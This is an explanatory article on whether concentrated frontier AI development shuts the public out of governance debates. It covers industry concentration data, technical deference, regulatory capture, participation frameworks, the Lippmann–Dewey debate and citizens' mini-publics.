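# How concentrated AI development can exclude the public from governance debates, and how to judge whether it does

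## Who builds frontier AI and what having a say means

AI governance consists of the laws, agency rules, company policies and international agreements that govern how people may build and use artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable systems, know the most about them and help to write the rules for them. Critics argue that this shuts the public out of the debate. To test that claim against a real bill, consultation or company programme, readers need to know how many companies build these systems and need a definition of "having a say" that is precise enough to check.

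A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer a question about a rash, whereas older systems did one job, such as sorting mail. A frontier model is usually ordinary a year later. A lab is a business, or part of one, that develops frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The public means people whom AI affects and who hold no office, stake or job in the industry or its regulation. Organised civil society (charities, unions, campaign groups) counts separately, because a campaign group can take part in a debate without the people it campaigns for being included.

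### Models, computing power and money

The usual figure for concentration comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by a Stanford University institute. Of the 95 "notable" models of 2025, companies alone produced 87 (91.6%), universities alone produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other bodies produced two. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for heavy citation. It is therefore not a complete count of models, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. Universities now almost never build notable models on their own, but the 91.6% is a poor guide to how many companies matter. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) made 42 of the 95, a little under half, and a dozen other companies made most of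 the rest.

The field looks narrower when measured by computing power, or compute, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also found that Google owned the most, thanks to chips of its own design. The data miss some owners, and the unit of measurement is rough. Each chip is converted into a number of "H100-equivalents" by comparing its rated speed with that of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

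OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they run on from cloud companies and own very little of it, so chip use has to be counted separately from chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five labs use roughly 6.1 million, a bit more than a third of the world total of 17.1 million given by Stanford HAI. This fits an earlier and more tentative analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The title includes "yet" because OpenAI and Anthropic may raise their share quickly in the next few years.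 The five companies that own 71% of AI compute are a different group, which does not include OpenAI.

Frontier AI is also expensive to build. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026, taken from company earnings releases and calls: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total is $828 billion, not far short of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence in a year. This is an upper limit because it uses the top of forecast ranges such as Meta's, which runs from $135 billion to $145 billion (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). The total also includes spending on things other than AI. Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion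 in 2025, also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Even after a large deduction for both, spending on this scale puts frontier AI out of reach for universities and most governments.

Outsiders with enough hardware can still examine models close to the frontier, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run or study. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

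### From few developers to missing questions

The argument that concentrated AI development excludes the public starts from how few companies develop frontier AI. Because there are so few, most of the knowledge about it is inside those companies, and officials who have to write rules depend on them for information. By supplying that information, the companies shape which questions officials ask, so officials do not ask the questions that the public would have asked.

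Every step in that chain is an empirical claim, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps. Private knowledge is the best documented. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary on the Stanford report from Fudan University. The result is an information asymmetry, in which the regulated company knows much more than the regulator or the public. But having few developers does not by itself produce secrecy, because companies can publish or withhold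 this information however many of them there are.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, write that because AI changes so fast, officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and who often have a direct interest in how governments regulate it. They offer this as background to a study of public consultations and did not measure it. To measure it for a particular bill, one could list the people the drafting office met and the sources of the technical claims in its briefing papers. This reliance can also turn into technical deference, which means leaving policy choices to technologists because the subject is technical. The case for deference rests on the claim that frontier AI is too complex for outsiders, which needs to be tested separately.

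It is harder to show that developers shape the questions. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options people discuss, and it leaves few traces because meeting records don't list the topics that never came up. Suppose a committee spends three hearings on how labs should test models for dangerous abilities and none on whether an employer may let a model decide whom to dismiss. The labs may have steered the committee toward testing, but it may also have no power over employment law, or its chair may have cared about dangerous abilities for years. Dates help separate these explanations. A topic that was in the first outline and disappeared after a round of company meetings is better evidence of the labs' influence than a topic that was never there. Studies of industry influence try to trace such changes systematically.

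To show that a debate left out the public's questions, an investigator first has to find out what those questions were. Sources include polls, letters to representatives and mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and then deliberate. The investigator should then compare the public's questions with what officials discussed, not only with what they enacted. If a legislature debated a popular proposal and voted it down, it didn't exclude the public, even though the result disappointed people.

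Evidence cannot settle whether exclusion is wrong. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run public consultations, lists as its first core value that people affected by a decision have a right to be involved in making it, which is a moral premise. A reader who thinks voting every few years is enough involvement could accept the whole chain of argument and still be untroubled by its conclusion.

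### Concentrated industries under public rules

Concentration alone does not prove that the public is excluded, because some of the most concentrated industries answer to public authorities. Households usually can't choose who owns their power lines, but in most American states a public commission must approve what a private electricity monopoly charges. Many states also pay a consumer advocate to question the company's figures before that commission. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and neither may sell a new type for passenger service until an aviation authority has certified it. In both industries, the law lets the authority require information that the company might not volunteer.

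The airliner example also shows that having a regulator doesn't guarantee the public a say. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. For frontier AI, an aide or reporter would want to know whether any authority can compel a lab to hand over information, whether that authority employs people able to evaluate it, and whether anyone outside government sees their findings.

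Critics often describe the worst case as regulatory capture. For a policy outcome to count as capture, it must both go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. If a legislature deletes a useless testing requirement after a lab's lobbyists object, the lobbyists had influence but the outcome did no harm, so this is not capture. If the requirement was valuable but the legislature had already decided to delete it to save money, the outcome is harmful but is still not capture, because the lobbying did not cause it. Lobbying for a stricter law that serves the public is not capture either, however much the lab gains.

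Both conditions are hard to establish. People disagree about what the public interest is, so anyone alleging capture should state their standard before looking at the outcome. Showing influence means showing that the industry caused the outcome, and a meeting followed by an amendment is only weak evidence of that. Capture and exclusion can also each occur without the other. Officials and two labs might agree on an excellent safety rule in private, giving the public no say. A government might also hold town halls for a year and then pass the industry's draft.

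### The five parts of having a say

Suppose a town's only bus company wants to scrap the evening service on route 14, and the council has to approve the new timetable. Riders have a say to the extent that they can do five things.

They can set the agenda. If the council asks which evening stops to cut, it has already decided to cut some. Riders who help set the agenda could add a smaller bus, a higher fare or a cut on another route to the options.

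Members of the public can be allowed to take part in a hearing and still be mostly absent from it. For example, a hearing at ten on a Tuesday morning in a hotel by the motorway is open to everyone, but the people in the room will mostly be company staff.

To have a say, people need to be able to get the relevant information. For example, if a bus company doesn't share its ticket data, a nurse on the late shift can describe her own journey home, but she can't answer a manager who says the bus runs empty.

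People who have a say can influence the result. Outsiders misjudge this part most often, because a good result can have other causes. If the evening bus survives because the price of diesel fell, the hearing didn't save it. Better evidence of influence would be a specific change, such as a last bus at 22:40 instead of 21:00, that the council links in its own papers to what the nurses told it.

Having a say also includes contestability, which is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision afterwards and get an answer or a remedy. An automatic thank-you from a complaints address does not count as an answer. A rider who can no longer get home, for instance, might appeal to a regional transport authority with the power to order the service restored.

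A council can do well on some of these and fail on others. It might fill an evening hearing with well-briefed people but ask them the wrong question. Or it might hold no hearing but leave riders a strong right of appeal, which has some value but puts the burden on those with time to use it.

### How much say an organiser offers

Practitioners often grade public involvement with IAP2's Spectrum of Public Participation. It has five levels, each with a goal and a promise to the public. Here are the levels applied to a decision about the bus company's timetable.

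| Level | What the organiser promises | On route 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed, with balanced facts | The council publishes the plan, the costs and the alternatives |
| Consult | To listen, and to report how the input influenced the decision | Riders comment on the plan and get a published reply |
| Involve | To work with people throughout, so that their concerns show in the options | Riders attend the meetings at which planners draft the timetables |
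| Collaborate | To develop options jointly and adopt people's advice as far as possible | Riders and planners choose a preferred timetable together |
| Empower | To carry out what people decide | The town votes, and the vote binds the council |

A higher level is not necessarily better. IAP2's Australasian branch explains that different levels are legitimate depending on the goals, the time frame, the resources and how much people care about the decision. The test is whether the organiser kept the promise that came with the level it chose. Aaronson and Moreno used the spectrum to study how Australia, Colombia and the United States had asked for public comment on AI, and described officials as "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop". The second-lowest level, "consult", includes a promise to tell people what became of their comments, so on that finding the three governments fell short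 of it, whatever they called the exercise.

The spectrum has gaps as a standard for frontier AI. It assumes that someone has already chosen the decision to be discussed, so it gives little help with agenda-setting. Neither its five promises nor IAP2's seven core values include a right to challenge the decision later. It is also a tool for organisers, who can pick a flattering label for themselves. IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* reports that some practitioners in a Canadian review wanted to strengthen the promises to the public and reconsider the words "Consult" and "Empower".

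### What "democratising AI" can mean

Companies often answer the charge of exclusion by pointing out that they are democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four different things under that phrase. (One of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind.)

Democratising use means making AI tools easy and cheap for many people to use. Microsoft meant this when it spoke of taking AI out of the ivory tower and putting it into every application. Democratising development means letting more people help to design and build AI. For example, more than a thousand volunteers around the world spent about a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising benefits, which the paper calls profits, means spreading the wealth that AI creates beyond the companies that control it. Democratising governance is the only one of the four that concerns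 having a say, because it means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how people use, develop, share and regulate AI.

The four kinds of democratisation can conflict. If most people wanted tight limits on a model that helps to design drugs, because it could also help to design poisons, a government that followed their wishes would democratise governance by restricting use. Seger and colleagues conclude that the value of wider access depends on the interests of the people it affects, rather than being inherent. They therefore give governance the leading role, because somebody has to decide who gets access, to what, and how much.

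People can use a chatbot widely without having a say in how it is governed. OpenAI's products reach around one billion people, by Epoch AI's count. Suppose one of them, a mother, thinks the chatbot should answer her teenage son's questions about dieting differently. She can use it all day, but that does not let her put the rule on the company's agenda or join the meeting where staff discuss it. She cannot see the test results that led them to the present wording. She can press the thumbs-down button, and a developer may well learn from it; Seger and colleagues list such feedback among the reasons for releasing AI tools widely. But the company decides what feedback to collect and what to do with it, and does not have to explain either decision to her. If she cancels her subscription, the company loses a customer and may never learn why. Even if she won an appeal against a ban on her own account,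 the rule about dieting would stay the same.

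## Testing the claim that frontier AI is too complex for outsiders

A lab could tell the mother that its rule about dieting is a technical matter, and that people who have never trained a model cannot write good rules for one. Applied to frontier AI as a whole, the same reply becomes an argument for keeping outsiders out of governance. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

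1. Nobody can write good rules for frontier AI without understanding what the models can do and which safeguards work.
2. Only people at the labs have that understanding.
3. Outsiders cannot acquire it, or hire people who have it, soon enough to write the rules.
4. People at the labs would write rules that serve the public.
5. Outsiders should therefore leave the rules to the labs.

Speakers who argue that governments should defer to the labs because the labs know more tend to leave out two premises the conclusion needs. The first is that governments can't hire the expertise they lack. A minister who can't design a bridge hires engineers, so this premise has to be shown for AI. The second is that the labs' motives can be trusted. A tobacco company may know more about cigarettes than anyone else, but few people would let it write the health warnings, because it profits from sales.

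### Who has made the argument

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, made this claim in an interview broadcast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023. In *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*, Al-Sibai quotes him as saying that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Schmidt wanted the existing companies to "define reasonable boundaries" instead. Fortune (2023) adds that he feared "premature" regulation, which in his view governments always write restrictively, and hoped that the main companies would agree not to race to the bottom.

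Schmidt has since sounded different. In an October 2023 talk, Schmidt said that governments would need to lead on regulation, though they would find it "tough" to anticipate every misuse (Harvard Gazette, 2023). In December 2024, Schmidt told an interviewer that "the technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions", a view credited to the late Henry Kissinger (Fortune, 2024). Quoting only the 2023 interview as Schmidt's settled opinion would leave out these later remarks.

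Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, is easier to misread because one quotation makes him sound like Schmidt, though he wanted a public regulator. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) quotes him as saying that "legislators lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines". That sentence does not appear in Lieu's op-ed, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023). The op-ed calls AI "complicated and still not well understood" and concludes that Congress should create an expert agency, as it did for medicines with the Food and Drug Administration. By September 2023, Lieu was presenting a national AI commission as a way to involve the American public, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

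Lieu's more recent statements put the responsibility on elected politicians. In July 2025, after a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws failed, Lieu said that "we should look to Congress" for rules (Insights Association's *Setting Regulatory Guardrails for AI* (2025)). A year later Lieu complained of being unable to name one law with AI guardrails that the House Republican leadership had passed that term (Ted Lieu's office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026)). That complaint is about priorities, not about whether legislators understand the technology.

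Officials sometimes defer before any company asks them to. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "tell us what rules to implement". Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* treats this moment as typical. In New Jersey, the sponsor of a bill to create a state AI officer said it was not in the state's interest for a legislator to "overprescribe" AI policy and, Mittelsteadt reports, wanted people with deep experience to frame it instead. A journalist collecting such remarks should note what each speaker wanted done, since "AI is hard" and "legislators need advisers" are both compatible with democratic regulation.

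### Separating facts, forecasts and values

In his interview, Schmidt moved from what is possible to what is reasonable. What a model can do is a technical question, but whether a limit on it is reasonable also depends on how much harm people will accept, who suffers it and what they get in return. Much of the argument for deference depends on treating these as one question, and an aide or reporter can separate them in five steps.

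1. Write the decision down as a choice between named options, including waiting.
2. List the questions on which the choice depends, and split any question that contains another. "Is the model safe?" contains both "how often does it fail?" and "how often is too often?"
3. Label each question. Someone could settle a question of fact now, by measuring or looking it up. Only later events can settle a forecast. On a question of value, two people could agree about every fact and forecast and still give different answers.
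4. Name the people who are competent to answer each question, and note which of them gain from a particular answer.
5. Change the answers one at a time, and see which changes reverse the decision.

The numbers in this example are all invented. A lab has built a model that reads hospital scans and moves urgent patients up the queue. It can release the model now or spend six months adding a safeguard. Releasing it now would save 5 lives over those six months through earlier diagnosis. But without the safeguard, there is a 1 in 200 chance that a fault would disable the scanning systems of many hospitals at once and kill 400 people. Waiting would remove that risk.

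| Question | Kind | Who is competent to answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the model fail in tests? | Fact | The lab's testers, and outside testers if they have access |
| How many hospitals could work without the system for a day? | Fact | Hospital managers and health officials |
| How likely is a mass failure within six months? | Forecast | Lab staff and independent safety engineers, none of them with certainty |
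| How many lives would earlier diagnosis save? | Forecast | Doctors and health economists |
| Is a death in a mass failure worse than a death from a late diagnosis? | Value | Patients and the wider public, through their representatives |
| May a company expose patients to this risk without asking them? | Value | The same people |

AI labs are best placed to answer only some of the technical questions. Their engineers know little, for example, about how a hospital ward copes when its computers fail.

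On the lab's figures, releasing now causes an average of 2 deaths (400 × 1/200) and prevents 5, so anyone who only counts lives would release. If independent engineers put the chance of a mass failure at 1 in 50, the average rises to 8 deaths, and waiting is better. The two options are equal at 1 in 80, and finding out whether the true chance is above or below that takes technical knowledge.

Suppose the lab's figure of 1 in 200 is correct, but the public regards a death in a disaster, among patients who never agreed to the risk, as three times as bad as a death from a late diagnosis. The 2 expected deaths then count as 6, which is more than the 5 lives saved, so waiting is better again. Any weight above 2.5 has this effect. Knowledge about the model can't show whether the right weight is one or three, so the engineers have no better claim than the patients to decide it.

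The same steps can also support the lab's position. If the chance of a mass failure were 1 in 20,000, the average would be 0.02 deaths, and the weight would have to exceed 250 before waiting became the better choice. Hardly anyone would set it that high, so the choice would in practice be technical. The public would lose little by leaving it to experts, as long as someone independent had checked the estimate.

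Facts and values do not always separate this cleanly, because choosing what to measure is a value judgement. If the lab tested for mass failures but never checked whether the model puts elderly patients lower in the queue, it has already decided which harm matters, even though the results will look purely technical. David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University, said in a 2023 article that Ted Lieu's office posted that the people designing these systems "are making value judgments, and they may not even know it". An outsider should therefore ask who chose the tests as well as what the tests found.

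### Deference to technologists

Deferring to technical experts can produce bad policy even on questions of fact, when the facts lie outside their field. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist who works on policy at the free-market Mercatus Center, thinks American officials have repeatedly made this mistake. In 2023, Mittelsteadt counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists and Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. All the members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, came from computing, Silicon Valley or the technical agencies.

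Showing that other people would have given different advice takes more than a membership list, so Mittelsteadt turns to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force. Congress commissioned it in 2020 to study a shared national pool of computing power and data that would let researchers and students do work only large companies could afford. Congress required all 12 of the task force's leaders to be technical experts in AI or related fields, although the Biden administration later added an economist and a non-technical policy expert to the supporting staff.

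Whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI is a question for economists. By Mittelsteadt's reading, the task force spent two paragraphs of its 104-page report describing that problem. Most of the rest covered how to build and run the resource, which is work that engineers do well. Mittelsteadt adds that, according to market research, computing costs are not a major barrier in most cases, so the task force had designed a solution to a problem that hardly existed.

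That last step is the weakest part of the case, at least for frontier AI, which costs far more than a university can afford. But the criticism of the process holds even if the task force guessed right. Without studying the barrier, it could not know how large the resource had to be, or whether some cheaper measure would do more. Mittelsteadt says that the resource may still be a good idea and that the task force did not fail.

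Mittelsteadt mostly proposes a wider range of experts. Under this proposal, Congress would stop requiring technical leadership, and agencies would recruit people who know about labour markets, copyright or schools. Mittelsteadt also welcomes meetings with unions and civil rights groups. A committee reformed this way would overlook less, but it could still decide the value questions in the hospital example without hearing from a patient.

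### Forgetting the laws that already apply

Legislators can sometimes regulate a new technology without understanding much about it, because an old law already covers what a company does with it. In *Innovation amnesia*, Schneider (2024), who teaches media studies, uses the title phrase to describe how an apparent innovation can lead people to disregard existing laws and norms. Schneider writes that when the leaders of internet companies testify before governments, a "familiar refrain" in news coverage is how little the politicians know. Schneider argues that such stories help the companies by supporting the idea that only people who fully understand a technology can regulate it. Schneider replies that legislators are experts in exercising power, which is what such hearings are really about.

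Ride-hailing apps are Schneider's main example. Companies such as Uber and Lyft claimed that their drivers had no right to the protections of people doing similar work, and legal scholars and courts have since described this as systematic misclassification. A labour inspector can find out who sets the fares and who can dismiss a driver without reading the app's code. Schneider finds the same pattern in privacy. American telephone companies generally cannot use the contents of calls to sell advertising, yet online platforms built an industry on the contents of messages. In competition policy, Lina Khan argued as chair of the Federal Trade Commission that applying century-old laws to the platforms was more urgent than writing new ones.

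The practical lesson is to describe what a company does without mentioning the technology, and then look for laws that cover it. For example, "a model ranks job applicants" becomes "an employer turns people away", and a country's rules against discriminatory hiring may already apply. However, Schneider chose the cases to illustrate a theory and did not count how often old law is enough. A legislature worried that a model could help someone design a poison may find no law that applies to the lab before it releases the model. Schneider also does not think forgetting is always harmful. The contraceptive pill helped women escape restrictive norms, and the M-Pesa mobile payment service made transactions much cheaper in East Africa while avoiding rules that applied to banks.

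Schneider would leave much of the response to the people a technology affects, arguing that they are the first to notice when it takes power away from them. Mittelsteadt gives a different answer, and the disagreement between these two views goes back a century.

### Lippmann and Dewey

In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too large and complicated for ordinary citizens to follow. He thought people acted on simplified pictures of a world they never saw, and that schooling could not make them competent to judge every issue. He wanted trained investigators to supply officials with facts, and the public to step in during crises and support or remove the people in charge.

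The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) but rejected the proposed remedy. He compared the public to someone wearing a shoe, who alone can tell where it pinches, even though the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He thought that experts who lose touch with the people they serve become a class with its own interests and stop knowing which problems need solving. He hoped better discussion would let people judge what experts told them, and citizens' panels on AI put a version of that idea into practice.

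Lippmann offers defenders of the labs less support than they might expect. He wanted investigators to be independent of the people who made and carried out decisions, so that nobody would shape the facts to suit a policy. A lab that tests its own model, interprets the results and writes the rule for release combines the roles that Lippmann wanted to keep apart. Dewey, however, does not support the view that the public can do without experts.

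### Shortages, bad rules and delay

Governments do lack expertise. Mittelsteadt cites a 2023 survey in which 87% of US federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies said a lack of expertise had caused earlier AI programmes to fail. The failed launch of Healthcare.gov in 2013, when the government could not deliver a working website for buying health insurance, shows that the problem is older than AI. An agency without this expertise may be unable to tell a good safety test from a bad one.

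Part of the shortage comes from earlier decisions to rely on companies. Oxford Political Review traces it to the public-sector reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, when many governments handed their computer systems to contractors and gradually lost the staff who understood them. If so, deferring to the labs because of the shortage is likely to prolong it, since officials who never have to judge a model will not learn how.

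Officials also sometimes overlook outsiders who have technical skill. The AI researcher Deborah Raji, one of the few people from civil society at a Senate forum in September 2023, suspected that many in government "falsely assume those groups are less familiar with the tech". A committee that lacks its own experts might consult universities and independent auditors before turning to the labs.

Teaching the public about AI is a slower remedy, and current courses may do little to prepare people to take part in governance. In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) examined four teaching frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four were designed to produce careful users of AI, and none seriously covered participation in its governance, though four frameworks are a small sample. Lund and Teel also argue that someone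 with modest technical skills can learn to ask why a system frames a question as it does, which a skilled programmer may never think to ask.

Well-meant rules can also fail to work as intended. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which should give regulators knowledge that only the labs would otherwise have. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI "systems", meaning models set up for a particular use, and not for general-purpose models themselves. A lab may therefore be unsure whether it has to report a problem with its model. Better technical advice might have prevented this gap, but a legal research institute, not a lab, published the criticism.

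Schmidt gave a congressional committee another example in May 2023, which Al-Sibai quotes. He said European law required an AI system to be able to explain itself if anyone used it for something critical, and "these systems today can't explain themselves". That inability is a matter of fact, but whether a bank may refuse a mortgage based on the output of a system that cannot give reasons is a question of value. A legislature that understood the limitation could still decide that banks may not, so such a rule doesn't necessarily mean that lawmakers misunderstood the technology.

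The speed of AI development is a stronger objection to regulation by legislatures than to regulation by government in general. Lieu and his staff needed more than two years to prepare a bill on a single use of AI, facial recognition by the police, and thought it would be virtually impossible for Congress to pass a separate law for every use. He proposed an agency, which can act faster and reverse its own mistakes. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* also recommends a body that focuses on AI and does not try to dictate every detail of how companies work. Neither proposal leaves the rules to the labs, although an agency would still have to recruit people who could earn far more in the industry.

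A philosophical objection goes further, and would stand even if everyone understood AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich offers five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for democratic legitimacy.
- Much of it duplicates institutions that already exist.
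- Participation uses up time and money, which creates injustices of its own.
- Participants can overlook moral problems.
- Wider participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

A parent with two jobs is less likely than a retired engineer to attend a workshop on model testing, which illustrates the objection about time. The objection about legitimacy is more open to dispute. Few people would want to vote on the colour of a chatbot's buttons, but some of the rules a lab sets for a service with a billion users look more like public policy. Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. His case is against mass participation in design choices, and it doesn't support letting companies regulate themselves.

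Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight sceptical arguments as plausible at first glance but mistaken. Someone persuaded by Himmelreich's argument about workshops can still hold that elected bodies should make the final decisions about acceptable risk.

### What the labs do not understand about their own models

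Schmidt's remark about systems that can't explain themselves also weakens the premise that the labs have the understanding needed to make good rules. Lund and Teel observe that most of the experts who design these systems do not fully know how they work. Engineers write the procedure by which a model learns, but that procedure sets billions of numerical values that nobody chose individually, and often nobody can say why those values produced a particular answer.

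AI labs know far more than outsiders about how to train a frontier model. They also know more about how it behaves in tests, mainly because they have the model first and can run more tests. They are nearly as ignorant as everyone else only about why it behaves that way.

For most rules, a model's behaviour matters more than its inner workings. Lieu compares AI with medicines. Scientists often do not know exactly how a drug acts on the body, so regulators rely on trials of its effects on patients. A regulator could judge a model in the same way. It would need access to the model, competent testers and enough time, all of which a law can provide. Outsiders can already run such tests on open-weight models.

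The labs' uncertainty also makes the value questions more important. When nobody can say how likely an accident is, someone has to decide whether the lab must show that a release is safe enough or the regulator must show that it is not. Engineers can report how uncertain they are, but they have no special authority on who should bear the consequences of being wrong.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

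Critics of the labs also often complain that when prominent technologists warn of human extinction, people stop paying attention to harms they can understand without technical knowledge, such as biased hiring software or faked pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, and *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public, singles it out among criticisms that try to push the subject of extinction aside. If the complaint is right, the experts' fears displace the public's own questions even though no one is barred from the debate.

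*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, surveyed 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, surveyed 4,800 Americans. Britons made up only about 14% of the total.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned one group of people to read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

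Reading about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

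In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some striking results were bound to turn up by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher among those who had read about extinction, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones.

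The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five short texts, not after years of news coverage. The main questions also let participants give high ratings to everything, whereas a legislative committee has limited time and may have to choose between discussing extinction and discussing hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes a similar distinction. It concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To test the complaint about institutions, researchers would have to compare how committees and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings of 2023.

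The ratings are useful evidence for a committee deciding which questions to take up. People who had just read that AI might end humanity still thought bias, misinformation and lost jobs were more likely. A committee therefore cannot justify hearing only about extinction by saying that the public has lost interest in other AI risks.

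## Whether people without technical training can deliberate on AI

Governments and universities have tried Dewey's idea by holding mini-publics on AI, under names such as citizens' assembly, citizens' jury and citizens' panel. DemocracyNext, a group that promotes mini-publics, counts more than 1,000 worldwide on all kinds of subjects. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes.

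### How a mini-public works

Details vary, but most organisers follow roughly these steps:

1. They invite a random sample of the population by letter, phone or text message.
2. From the people who volunteer, they draw a panel of about 30 to 200. They usually stratify the draw, which means adjusting it so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age and sex.
3. They give members a briefing, which should set out the main facts and the best arguments for each option.
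4. Members question experts, ideally experts who disagree with one another.
5. Members discuss the subject in small groups, while a facilitator keeps the talkative ones from taking over.
6. They write recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, they fill in a questionnaire instead.
7. The organisers ask the same questions before and after, to see what people learned and whether they changed their minds.

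Participants' answers may change between the two surveys for reasons other than the discussion, such as reading the news or talking to friends. Some organisers therefore also survey a control group, whose members do not deliberate. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, who deliberated in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, including its effects on work, healthcare and housing.

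### Where self-selection enters

The numbers in this example are invented. An organiser posts 10,000 letters in a region where 40% of adults have a degree. Among the recipients, 5% of graduates and 2% of non-graduates volunteer.

| | Graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Volunteers | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Panel from a simple draw | about 31 | about 19 | 50 |
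| Panel from a stratified draw | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The stratified draw gives each volunteer without a degree a 1 in 4 chance of a seat and each graduate a 1 in 10 chance. This corrects the balance on education, but organisers can correct only for traits they have asked about. Suppose a quarter of the region's adults follow news about AI, and 8% of them volunteer, compared with 1.6% of everyone else. The 320 volunteers then include 200 who follow AI news. If they make up the same share of graduate and non-graduate volunteers, they will take about 31 of the 50 seats, compared with 12 or 13 in a cross-section of the region's adults.

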